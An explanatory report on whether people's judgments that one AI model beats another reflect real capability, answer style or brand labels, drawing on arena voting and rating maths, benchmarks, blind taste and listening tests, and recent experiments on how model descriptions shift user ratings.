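# Do Human Judgments of AI Model Improvement Track Capability or Surface Style?

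## What goes into a judgment that one model is better

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers release new versions every few months, and each time people ask whether the new one is better than the last. Tests with answer keys answer part of that question. The rest of the answer comes from people who read what the models write and say which response they prefer. These people include visitors to public voting sites, reviewers, paid raters and ordinary users. Developers use their judgments when choosing a version to release and training the next one, so it matters whether those judgments reflect a real gain in ability, the look of the answers, a famous name or the reader's expectations.

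Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, whether to pay off a loan early. It replies with correct arithmetic in a small table, with the recommendation in bold. One reader likes the answer because the sums are right. Another likes it because the table let her find the recommendation in two seconds. A third has heard that this is Anthropic's newest model, and is partly persuaded by that before he reaches the second line. All three give the same report, that the new model is an improvement.

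A careful reviewer can assess capability and style separately, which a single vote for the better model does not allow. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) told readers that for most everyday purposes the model would not be appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, that they "might or might not prefer its style", and that its advantage lay in hard, complex or long tasks. Mowshowitz knew which model was under review, so the judgment was not blind.

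### Capability, substance, style and preference

A model's capability is how well it does across many tasks whose success someone can check without asking whether anyone liked the answer. For example, someone can check a program the model wrote by running tests on it. Substance is what a single answer says, including whether it is correct and complete.

A more capable model often gives no better an answer than a weaker one, because even a weak model can answer an easy question well. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a well-known public voting site, compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model of the time, on 30 user prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% of those on movie recommendations. The judge was another model, GPT-4-Turbo, so these are not human verdicts. Someone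 who had asked only about movies would have correctly seen that the answers were roughly equal in quality, but wrongly concluded that the models were equally capable.

Style means the features of an answer that can change while its content stays the same, such as length, formatting, tone and emoji. Preference is a person's choice when asked which answer is better, and it can depend on any mixture of style and content.

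Style is sometimes part of quality. Numbered steps, for example, make a recipe easier to follow. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of votes on the French government's comparison site Compar:IA, cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants. The meta-analysis found that, on average, headings, typographical emphasis and visual pointers in teaching materials helped people retain and apply what they learned, and lowered the mental effort they reported. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that learning from a textbook is different from choosing between two chatbots, but a reader still benefits from finding the important line faster. Bold type doesn't help when the figure it highlights is wrong, and it has no obvious use in a translation.

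Length is hard to classify as style or substance. Padding is style, because removing it doesn't change the answer's content, but some answers are longer because they cover more, which is substance. Formatting is also hard to classify. When a neatly organised answer wins, the neatness may have swayed the reader regardless of content, or the stronger model may also organise its answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine from voting records how much each explanation contributes. That would require an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content the same.

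### Four influences on a verdict

With those terms in place, a verdict depends on four things:

verdict = f(substance, style, label; standard)

The label is whatever the judge knows or believes about where the answer came from, such as the model's name, its version number, or a description like "our most capable model yet". The standard is what the judge counts as good and how carefully she looks. It comes after the semicolon because it sets how much each of the other three counts. An accountant who checks every figure and a student who skims can disagree about the same text with the same label.

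The formula lists the influences on a judgment, but they may not simply add up. For instance, a trusted name might make a reader check less, so that the label changes how much the substance counts.

| Influence | Where it sits | In a blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | In the answer | Stays |
| Style | In the answer | Stays |
| Label | In what the judge knows of the source | Goes, unless identity leaks |
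| Standard | In the judge | Stays |

A blind test removes only the label that identifies which model wrote each answer. The answers themselves can still reveal the model to the judge, a failure known as identity leakage. This happens when a model begins an answer with its own name, and it could also happen less obviously when a model has a recognisable style.

Comparing answers in pairs corrects for differences in how strictly people judge, but not for differences in what they care about. Chiang and colleagues chose this design because they could not expect a large crowd to apply one grading rubric. A harsh judge and a lenient one would give the same answer different marks out of ten, yet both can say that A beats B. The correction works only when people see both answers together, because someone who compares today's model with a memory of last year's may have changed standards in between.

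The standard that judges apply affects how often they prefer a model, as Chiang and colleagues found when they checked votes from their own site. They gave graduate students at Berkeley past comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker Llama-2-13b and told them to fact-check the answers using a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The site's visitors had preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of cases; the two students whose results the paper reports preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. Both groups saw the same text with the model names hidden, so the difference came from who was judging and how carefully they checked. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the two students agreed with each other on only 79.4% of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, mostly because some prompts have no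 single right answer.

### How an arena collects a vote

An arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. Its founding paper, its *FAQ* and its guide *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (last updated in November 2026) describe the voting process step by step.

1. A visitor types a prompt. The site sets no questions of its own.
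2. The site draws two models and sends the prompt to both. Their answers appear without names.
3. The visitor reads the answers and, if undecided, can continue the conversation with the same two models.
4. The visitor votes for one answer. The original design also has two buttons for the undecided, "tie" and "both are bad". A vote that picks a side is a decisive vote.
5. The site reveals both names. Votes cast after this point do not count towards the ranking.
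6. For the next prompt, the site draws a new pair.

To keep the test blind, Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to drop conversations that mention a model or company by name. Some of the anonymous models are unreleased versions that developers submit under codenames to see how the public responds. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it appears on the public ranking. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, but Arena keeps those votes for research and leaves them out of the ranking.

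The votes reflect the standards of the people who choose to vote. Chiang and colleagues expected these to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Conversations in their data averaged 1.3 turns, so a typical vote rests on one question and a pair of replies. Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024, works in much the same way, and 88.7% of the decisive French-language votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed came after a single question. Their data did not include voters' reasons.

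### From votes to ratings

A pile of votes says that A beat B so many times, B beat C so many times, and so on. To turn this into a ranking, arenas use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every model one number, its rating R. On the usual scale, the chance that A wins a decisive vote against B is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero, 10^0 is 1, and the chance is one half. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the chance is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is odds of ten to one. The 400 in the formula sets this scale, a convention that comes from the Elo ratings of chess players.

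The formula also works in reverse, converting a win rate into a rating gap. If a new model wins 63% of decisive votes against the old one, its odds of winning are 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70. The base-10 logarithm of 1.70 is about 0.231, and multiplying that by 400 gives a lead of about 92 points.

| Rating lead | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 92 | 63% |
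| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In practice a computer fits all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable. Papers often write the formula with e in place of 10, which gives the same predictions on a different scale. One unit on that scale is 400/ln(10), or about 174 rating points.

Giving each model a single number is a strong simplification, since it assumes that if one model leads a second and the second leads a third, the two leads add up to the first model's lead over the third. In data from Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo won 68% of its comparisons with an older GPT-4, a lead of about 131 points. The older GPT-4 won 80% against the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct, a lead of about 241 points. The two leads add up to 372 points, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo should beat Mistral-7B-Instruct 89.5% of the time. It won 90% of their comparisons, but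 there were only 144 of them, and not every trio of models will fit so well.

Only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction, and Zilinskas and colleagues set the average at 1,000 only as a reference point. The differences are also estimates. After 213,576 votes, Chiang and colleagues could confidently rank GPT-4-Turbo first, but could only place Claude 2.1 somewhere between 6th and 18th.

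A gap in points measures voters' preference for one model over another, by their own standards. Taken at face value, the visitors' 81.2% for GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13b converts to a lead of about 254 points. The two fact-checking students' figures for the same pair convert to about 370 and 329. An extension called style control adds measured style differences to the formula, but it also starts from the votes.

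### Votes as training data

Votes help shape models as well as rank them. A developer collects preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person preferred, and trains a second system, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Arenas can be one source of such data. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that some of their feedback goes to developers to help them build better models, and under its evaluation policy it shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models on the site. Traits that win votes can therefore end up in the next model. Zilinskas and colleagues raise the possibility that rankings reward more conspicuous presentation, though their data cannot show how much substance would be lost as a result.

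### Measures that do not depend on votes

To find out whether human verdicts follow capability, researchers need a measure of capability that does not depend on votes. As of late 2026, the main candidates are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with checkable answers. Examples include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale and leaves out arena-style ratings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. When C equals D,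 the expected score is 50%. The formula closely resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The index also has weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. A single number also hides differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Astra a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to grade. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) therefore tried models on their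 organisation's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) followed up the next month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an Epoch employee.

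## What blind and sighted tests of other products found

The label is the only one of the four influences on a verdict that an experimenter can remove without changing the product or the judge. Researchers were doing this with beer, cola, loudspeakers and violins long before chatbots existed. Most of these products are easier to study than a chatbot because an experimenter can pour the same beer twice and change only the label on the bottle.

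### Subtracting the blind result from the sighted one

The design needs two rounds of judging. In one, people rate a set of products with the names hidden. In the other, the same people or similar ones rate the same products with the names shown. Then, for each product:

label effect = sighted rating − blind rating

Suppose listeners in a blind test give loudspeaker A 6 out of 10 and loudspeaker B 5. If both gain a point when the names are visible, the labels have raised the ratings without changing the ranking. If A instead loses half a point and B gains a full one, B leads by 6 to 5.5 and the ranking reverses. This happens whenever the labels favour the lower-rated product by more than the gap in the blind test.

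Seeing a label can also make people less sensitive to real differences, and average ratings may not show this loss. To detect it, the experimenter has to change the sound itself, for example by moving a loudspeaker into a corner where the bass booms. If blind listeners then lower their ratings by two points and sighted listeners don't change theirs, the sighted listeners are rating the loudspeaker on what they already believe about it.

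The subtraction works only if nothing else changes between the rounds. Two groups may have different tastes, and if one group does both rounds, what it learned in the first may affect its judgments in the second.

### Names on drinks

The simplest test of a brand name's effect uses the same drink in both cups. In a 2004 study by McClure and colleagues, people chose Coke and Pepsi equally often in blind tastings, according to Live Science's *Cola Wars Fought in the Brain*. Participants then chose between two cups of Coke, only one of which was labelled. They preferred the labelled cup 73% of the time, according to Stanford Law School's *Neuro-Cola* (2008), which reported on a talk by McClure. On the rating scale that arenas use, a 73% preference is a lead of about 173 points.

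When both cups held Pepsi, the label made no significant difference, so the effect came from Coke's name in particular. However, when Kuhn and Gallinat later gave 15 people one cola mixture under several names, people enjoyed it more as "Coke" or "Pepsi" than under a generic name, according to Pacific Standard's *Brands Are Imprinted on Our Brains*. Perhaps people prefer a cola labeled Pepsi to one labeled as an unknown brand, but not to one in a plain cup.

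The Association for Psychological Science's *strange brew* describes experiments that tested whether knowing what is in a beer changes how it tastes or only how people rate it. Drinkers tried beer containing balsamic vinegar. Some learned about the vinegar before tasting, some afterwards and some not at all. Only those who knew beforehand judged the beer differently. If people had only been adjusting their answers to fit what they knew, those who found out afterwards should have judged it differently too.

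Allison and Uhl's 1964 beer test is often cited as proof that labels influence how beer tastes to drinkers. They left bottles of five brands at the homes of adult beer drinkers in the American Midwest (a few hundred, according to Money magazine), who drank and rated them over a week. For the blind part, they soaked off the labels and wire-brushed the caps. Participants rated their preferred brands higher when the bottles were labeled, but showed almost no preferences when the labels were removed.

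A later test by Uhl and Mauser (1979), reported in *Allison and Uhl Revisited*, came out differently. They pointed out that the original five brands were very alike, because the researchers had picked the main competitors of a sponsor's beer. In the new test, 240 students in Canada compared pairs of beers from nine brands, ranging from light lagers to ales, sometimes with names and sometimes with code numbers. The names had no significant effect on which beer people preferred, although the result came close to the paper's strict 1% threshold. The names did change how strong, light, heavy-bodied and filling the beers seemed, but not how bitter, smooth or carbonated.

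Someone who guesses both times will show no label effect, so the lack of one doesn't prove that people can taste a difference. The better evidence is that the beers still fell into a lighter group and a heavier group when the names were removed, and only two of the nine changed groups. Uhl and Mauser suggest that labels may mainly influence how people judge beers within a group, where the products are already similar. The two disagreed about whether their result would hold outside the laboratory.

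### Loudspeakers people could see

At the loudspeaker maker Harman, some marketing, sales and engineering staff opposed blind testing because they thought that trained professionals were immune to bias from what they saw. Olive (2009) recalled in *The Dishonesty of Sighted Listening Tests* that no published study could settle the argument, so he and his colleague Floyd Toole ran their own with 40 Harman employees.

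Toole and Olive (1994), in *Hearing is Believing vs. Believing is Hearing*, compared four loudspeakers. Models G and D were large, expensive Harman products, identical except for the circuit that divides the sound between their drivers. Model T was a competitor's prestigious $3,600 loudspeaker. Harman's Model S was a small, cheap plastic system that had sounded better in earlier tests than its price and size suggested. In the main experiment, 25 people listened with the loudspeakers hidden behind a cloth screen. Another 15 listened without the screen, after learning each loudspeaker's brand, model and price. The experimenters matched the loudness to within half a decibel, played short loops of four pieces of music, and changed the loudspeakers' positions halfway through. On the ten-point scale, half a point meant a slight preference and more than two points a strong one.

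All three kinds of label effect appeared. Sighted listeners gave higher ratings overall, and G and D gained significantly. Blind listeners slightly preferred S to T, but sighted listeners preferred T. Loyalty to their employer should have helped S, so its size, price and plastic case apparently influenced them more. Sighted listeners also responded less to the sound. A loudspeaker's position in a room changes how it sounds, and the test used two sets of positions. Blind listeners had no clear preference in one set and strong preferences in the other, while sighted listeners gave much the same ratings in both.

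Different people took part in the blind and sighted tests, so Toole and Olive repeated the experiment with four experienced listeners who did both, in the same seats. In the blind round, the loudspeakers got similar ratings. When the four listeners could see the loudspeakers, their ratings of G and D rose by roughly the equivalent of a moderate preference, while T's rose slightly and S's fell slightly. Their ratings also hardly varied with the music anymore. Four people is a very small sample, and all of them did the blind round first, but differences in taste between two groups can't explain this result.

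The blind listeners heard real differences. In the main experiment they also preferred G and D to S and T, and experienced and inexperienced men had the same preferences. They were sensitive to position again in the repeat. Across all the tests in the main experiment, T's average rating varied by 2.3 points depending on where people sat, while S's varied by only 0.8. Physical measurements explained T's variation by showing that its sound changed unevenly with the listener's angle, in the range of the human voice.

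An engineer had tuned one of Harman's two large models for supposedly German tastes. In blind tests, neither Germans nor anyone else reliably preferred one model to the other, so Harman sold a single version across Europe.

Toole and Olive stressed that none of the four loudspeakers was bad and that the label effects might have been weaker or stronger with less evenly matched products. The screen hid brand, price and appearance together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

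### Violins without their reputation

Violins made by Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Italy sell for millions. In *Preferences among old and new violins* (2012), Fritz, Curtin and colleagues asked whether the price and history might explain some of the pleasure of playing one. They had in mind a 2008 experiment by Plassmann and colleagues, in which people found a wine more pleasant when told it cost more. In *How context alters value* (2017), Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues gave people identical wines at different stated prices, and the price again affected how pleasant they said the wine tasted.

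In the violin test, 21 experienced players came one at a time to a hotel room in Indianapolis. They wore welders' goggles in dim light, and a dab of scent on each violin masked its smell. They had 20 minutes to try six violins and choose the one they would most like to take home. Three were new, and the other three were old, two made by Stradivari and one by Guarneri. The old violins were worth about $10 million together, roughly a hundred times as much as the new ones. Thirteen players chose a new violin, and eight of them chose the same one, which made it the favourite. One of the Stradivaris was chosen only once, and six players named it as their least favourite. Seventeen players answered a question about where their chosen violin came from. Three guessed correctly, seven guessed wrongly and seven had no idea.

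This test shows only that the old violins' supposed superiority did not appear when players couldn't identify them. It had no sighted round, so it doesn't measure a label effect. It also had too few players to establish that violinists generally prefer new instruments, since the share who would choose an old one could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 62%. The selection may have favoured the new violins, because the team picked them from a larger pool for their impressive playing qualities but borrowed the old ones on condition that nobody adjusted them or even changed the strings. Curtin, one of the two lead researchers, makes violins.

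### Short trials and the value of a name

According to National Geographic, one distinguished violinist responded, "You don't test a Ferrari in a parking lot." Audio enthusiasts have a similar complaint. The Stereophile article *blind double blind and not so blind* argued that switching quickly between hidden products leaves listeners stressed and confused. Ulrich Horbach, commenting on Olive's article, argued that short comparisons favour loudspeakers with an appealing tone, whereas low distortion and good stereo imaging matter more in long-term use.

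The Indianapolis results partly support the critics. In an earlier part of each session, players had one minute with each violin in a pair. When the same pair came up again, only 11 of the 21 players made the same choice, about what chance would produce. Players showed clearer preferences when they had 20 minutes and could go back and forth between violins. They may also have chosen inconsistently because the violins in the repeated pairs were about equally good.

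Olive replied to Horbach that blind tests can also be long, and that he knew of no studies supporting Horbach's claims. He suspected that people who hear only one loudspeaker for a long time get used to faults they would notice in a direct comparison.

The violin researchers ran a longer test with help from Hugues Borsarello, a soloist who had objected to the hotel-room setting. In *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2014) gave ten renowned soloists two 75-minute sessions each, one in a rehearsal room and one in a 300-seat concert hall near Paris. Curtin explains in *Stradivari in Paris* that the soloists could play with a pianist and ask a listener of their choice for advice. This time the team used blind trials to select the old violins as well as the new. Six of the ten soloists chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour, and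 about half of the soloists' guesses about the violins' ages were right.

In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017) then tested audiences of 55 people near Paris and 82 in New York. Both audiences thought the new violins carried better in the hall. The team also asked the New York listeners which violins they preferred, and they generally chose the new ones.

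These tests answer the complaint about the hotel room, but two and a half hours is still much less than a season of concerts. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* raises a different problem, that live comparisons suffer from fading memory and unmatched loudness. It cites blind tests with recordings, where listeners could switch back and forth freely, that came out in Stradivari's favour. Loudness could matter a good deal, since blinding removes the influence of a famous name but not the influence of loudness. Curtin reports that the soloists found the new violins louder, and that the New York audience's preferences closely followed how well each violin carried.

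Another objection is that the name is part of what a buyer enjoys. One Indianapolis player, later a prizewinner, had just chosen a new violin when the researchers asked him where he thought it came from. He said, "I hope it's an [old] Italian." Olive accepts that sighted tests are useful for learning how brand, price and design affect buyers. A name can also carry information that a short trial can't, as when wine critics use a producer's record to predict how a bottle will age. A sighted test may well be better for predicting whether someone will be happy with a purchase, but researchers have to hide the names to find out whether the sound itself has improved.

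### From loudspeakers to chatbots

The subtraction works for AI answers too, but there is no reason to expect effects of the same size. Coke's 73% reflects decades of advertising, whereas a new model's name may be a week old. The beer and loudspeaker results suggest that a label affects judgments more when the products are close in quality. If so, a famous name should matter more for movie recommendations, where a strong model and a weak one did about equally well, than for programming, where one clearly won. The objection about short trials is also stronger for AI, since a typical arena vote follows a single question, which can't show how well a model handles a week of someone's work.

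The largest difference between chatbots and these products is that a chatbot's output depends partly on the person using it. A beer is the same whoever opens the bottle, and a loudspeaker playing the same recording in the same spot produces the same sound whatever the listener believes. But someone who thinks she is using the best model available may set it a harder task, explain the task more fully or try again after a poor reply. She then gets different answers, so the gap between sighted and blind ratings reflects changes in both her judgment and what the model wrote. Violins fall in between, because a player who knows she is holding a Stradivari may play it differently.

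Researchers can separate the two by saving one answer and showing it to different people under different names. The text, like the beer in a bottle, then stays the same, so any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the label. This method doesn't measure any effect the label has on how people use a model. To study that, researchers have to let people talk to the chatbot themselves, for example by giving them two identical chatbots and calling one "new".

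## How names and expectations change ratings of the same model

In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people four pairs of products to try: computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked in exactly the same way, but they differed in cosmetic details such as colour or font, and one was labelled "old" and the other "new". The team varied which version got which label and the order in which people tried them, so that neither the cosmetic differences nor the order could favour "new" overall.

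Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new", close to the 73% who chose the labelled cup of Coke. The 77% is the maximum across several kinds of product, so it isn't necessarily the result for chatbots. The label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Chatbot ratings followed participants' preferences instead, and participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other.

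The 11.6% shows that someone can try two identical chatbots and conclude that one was clearly better. A chatbot can answer the same request differently on two tries, so some participants may have gotten better answers from one of them. The 11.6% isn't a label effect, because people usually give higher ratings to whatever they prefer.

Some participants may also have been trying to please the researchers. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dell and colleagues, in which people favoured whichever of two identical options they thought the researcher had made. A "new" label in a laboratory could give the same kind of hint. But the preference for new things also appears outside technology. *Consumer Mere Newness Bias* describes a series of studies in which people preferred newly released goods to older ones of identical quality. The preference even extended to die rolls, where quality can't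 differ.

Fortune (2015) described an experiment in which people playing a computer game first heard that a random generator would choose the map, and then that a new AI system would choose one to suit their skill. They enjoyed the "AI" round more, although the game was the same. New players who each played only one round showed the same bias, so the order of the rounds can't explain it. Kosch and colleagues later told some people that a system for helping with word puzzles would adapt to them, and others that it wouldn't. According to Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, the first group expected to perform better, though the system adapted to nobody. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that an AI was caring, manipulative or neutral, which changed how they saw it and talked to it.

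In all these experiments, the product stayed the same. Researchers have to vary both the label and the model's capability to find out whether people still notice a real difference in capability after a label has set their expectations.

### Six models and misleading descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, did this with 162 people in the United States and six models from two families. The GPT models, from weakest to strongest, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Claude models were Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.

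Each participant used one model after seeing a landing page that introduced it. The page gave a name, release year, knowledge cutoff date, and scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity, alongside the scores of the other models in the family. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the models' positions on Arena's leaderboards. For two thirds of the participants, the page described another model from the same family instead of the one they used. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5.

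| Model in use | Page for the weakest model | Page for the middle model | Page for the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Strongest | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

Each of the nine combinations had 18 participants, nine per family, which made 54 oversold, 54 matched and 54 undersold.

Everyone then did three tasks in the same order, with at least five minutes on each and a $10 bonus for the best result. They tried to generate an image that matched a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The image generator DALL-E 3 produced all the pictures, so in that task the models only helped word the request.

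Before and after the session, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7. Before and after each task, they rated their confidence that they could do it well with the chatbot. After each task, they also reported whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. GPT-5 scored the finished work from 1 to 5.

### Ratings before and after use

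The descriptions affected people's ratings before they typed anything. Oversold participants rated their model's intelligence 5.46 on average, and undersold participants rated theirs 4.79. The difference is 0.66 standard deviations, or about two thirds of the typical spread between individuals. For usefulness and ease of use, oversold participants averaged 4.21 and undersold participants averaged 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations.

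Most of the difference in perceived intelligence came from the unflattering pages. People who read an accurate page gave an average rating of 5.33. Overselling raised that by only 0.13 points, which could be chance, while underselling lowered it by 0.54. Perhaps people already expected a chatbot to be fairly intelligent, so a flattering page could do little to raise their opinion. Comparing only the strongest and weakest pages would probably show a larger effect, because a third of the oversold group and a third of the undersold group read the same middle page.

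The paper's description of the procedure probably contains a mistake. One sentence puts the first ratings before the landing page, which would mean the page couldn't have caused the difference. The rest of the paper treats the ratings as coming after the page, and chance alone would produce a gap in perceived intelligence this large in only about one in a thousand such experiments.

After three tasks, undersold participants had raised their ratings and oversold participants had lowered theirs. Ratings in the matched group also fell slightly. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. However, they report the changes in ratings but not the average ratings after use, and they give no statistical test of the remaining gap.

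They also found that the more a page undersold or oversold a model, the more people revised their ratings. This shows that people corrected their first impressions, but it doesn't show that the page had a lasting effect. Suppose everyone had ended up rating their model's intelligence at 5, whatever they had read. Someone who started at 5.5 would have come down by 0.5, and someone who started at 4.8 would have gone up by 0.2. The revisions would still have depended on the page, even though its influence on the ratings had disappeared.

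The groups are also hard to compare after use because they used models of different quality. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest, so 36 of the 54 oversold participants used a bottom-tier model and 18 a middle one, while 36 of the undersold participants used a top-tier model and 18 a middle one. The more flattering the description, the weaker the model tended to be (correlation −0.67).

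This imbalance makes any remaining gap more impressive, since the oversold group would have rated worse models higher. But it also makes the narrowing harder to interpret. Oversold participants may have lowered their ratings largely because most had a weak model, and people with a better model might have kept more of their first impression. The cleanest comparison is among people who used the middle models, because they saw all three pages in equal numbers, but there were only 54 of them.

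### The quality of the work

Better models led to better work. Morabito and colleagues estimated the effects of the model and its description together, which accounts for the imbalance between the groups. Each step up in the model's real tier raised the quality score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step in the description, from undersold to matched to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which could easily be chance. The model's tier made a clear difference to the job messages and the funny phrases but not to the images, as expected, since the same system drew them all.

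The experiment found no sign that a flattering description improves people's work, but it was too small to rule out a moderate improvement. The plausible range for the effect per step, calculated from the reported p-value, is −0.11 to 0.38. The upper end is almost as large as the estimated effect of a better model.

Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The numbers below show how many standard deviations a rating changed for each standard deviation of the predictor.

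| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither number for quality is statistically different from zero, but the other four are. The paper concludes that people's ratings after use reflect what they heard about a model at least as much as the model itself. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table, partly because the quality scores are noisy.

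Three human raters scored a sample of the same work, and GPT-5's scores correlated only about 0.30 with their average. The raters agreed with each other no better. For the job messages and the funny phrases, where the model's tier mattered, GPT-5's correlations with the raters were 0.17 and 0.16. Scores this noisy can hide a real relationship. If they correlated 0.3 with true quality, and true quality correlated 0.5 with the change in ratings, the study would on average find a correlation of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. With 162 people, that is slightly too small to distinguish from zero.

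The real noise is probably less severe, because the overall score averages three tasks, the human raters were an imperfect standard, and the scores still distinguished strong models from weak ones. GPT-5 was also one of the six models in the experiment. It scored work from the GPT family 0.33 points higher than the human raters did and work from the Claude family 0.15 points higher, although the difference between the families may be due to chance.

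A second problem is that the table covers changes in ratings, not final ratings. Someone could correctly learn that she is using GPT-5, do excellent work with it and rate its intelligence 6 both before and after. Her case would count as high quality with no change, even if the quality of the work is why she still gives the model a 6. The lack of a link between quality and change therefore doesn't show that good work has no effect on people's final opinion. On the other hand, the undersold group had the better models and its ratings rose, which should have produced some link, so it is a little surprising that the scores show almost none for usefulness.

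The strong result for expectations is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who has just reported that a model exceeded her expectations will tend to rate it higher than she did at the start. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two questions were asked at different times and on different scales, so the link isn't automatic. But a model can exceed expectations because the description was modest or because the work was good, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

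The findings of Morabito and colleagues apply more directly to satisfaction surveys, ratings inside a named product and first reactions to a new release than to the preference data behind public leaderboards, although the paper extends its conclusion to that data. In the experiment, everyone read a page about the model and then rated that model alone. Arena votes are blind, so a launch announcement can affect a vote only if the voter recognises the model. The paper itself recommends hiding the model's identity, as Arena does.

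### Three stars or five

Klesel and Messer told 365 people in the United Kingdom that they could choose between two models, both with the invented name GREGALE. One had five stars out of five for performance and the other had three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Some participants also saw an energy label like the ones on European household appliances, which gave the five-star model a poor F and the three-star model a good B.

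Of the people who saw the energy label, 39.3% chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% of those who didn't see it. The label had a larger effect on people who cared more about the environment.

Among the 173 people who saw the energy label, those who chose three stars were less satisfied afterwards than those who chose five (median 5.33 against 6.00) and rated the quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. The result is consistent with the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, in which unflattering pages led to lower ratings, but here the participants picked their own star rating. Those who gave up two stars to save energy may have been less enthusiastic about AI to begin with, or may have felt they had made a sacrifice. Those who chose five stars may have wanted to feel they had chosen well. An experiment that assigned the star ratings at random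 could rule out these explanations.

### Effects on behaviour and results

A label could change how people use a model without changing their opinion of it, or change their opinion without changing how they use it. In Klesel and Messer's experiment, people who thought they had the weaker model wrote about as many prompts as the others (a median of 4.5 versus 4), and of about the same length. Klesel and Messer calculated that their study had little chance of detecting small differences in the number or length of prompts.

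Morabito and colleagues did find differences, mainly in the last task, which was making up funny phrases. Oversold participants sent more messages and left less time between them, while undersold participants wrote longer messages and more often built on the model's earlier suggestions. Oversold participants also handed in phrases closer to the model's own wording, with an average similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.17 for undersold participants.

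Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the descriptions, but the imbalance between the groups could also explain them. Someone using GPT-3.5 has more reason to type "try again" than someone using GPT-5, whatever description they saw on the landing page, and the reported comparisons of behaviour don't adjust for which model people used. The funny phrases always came last, so the difference may have grown because people had spent longer with the model rather than because the task was more open-ended.

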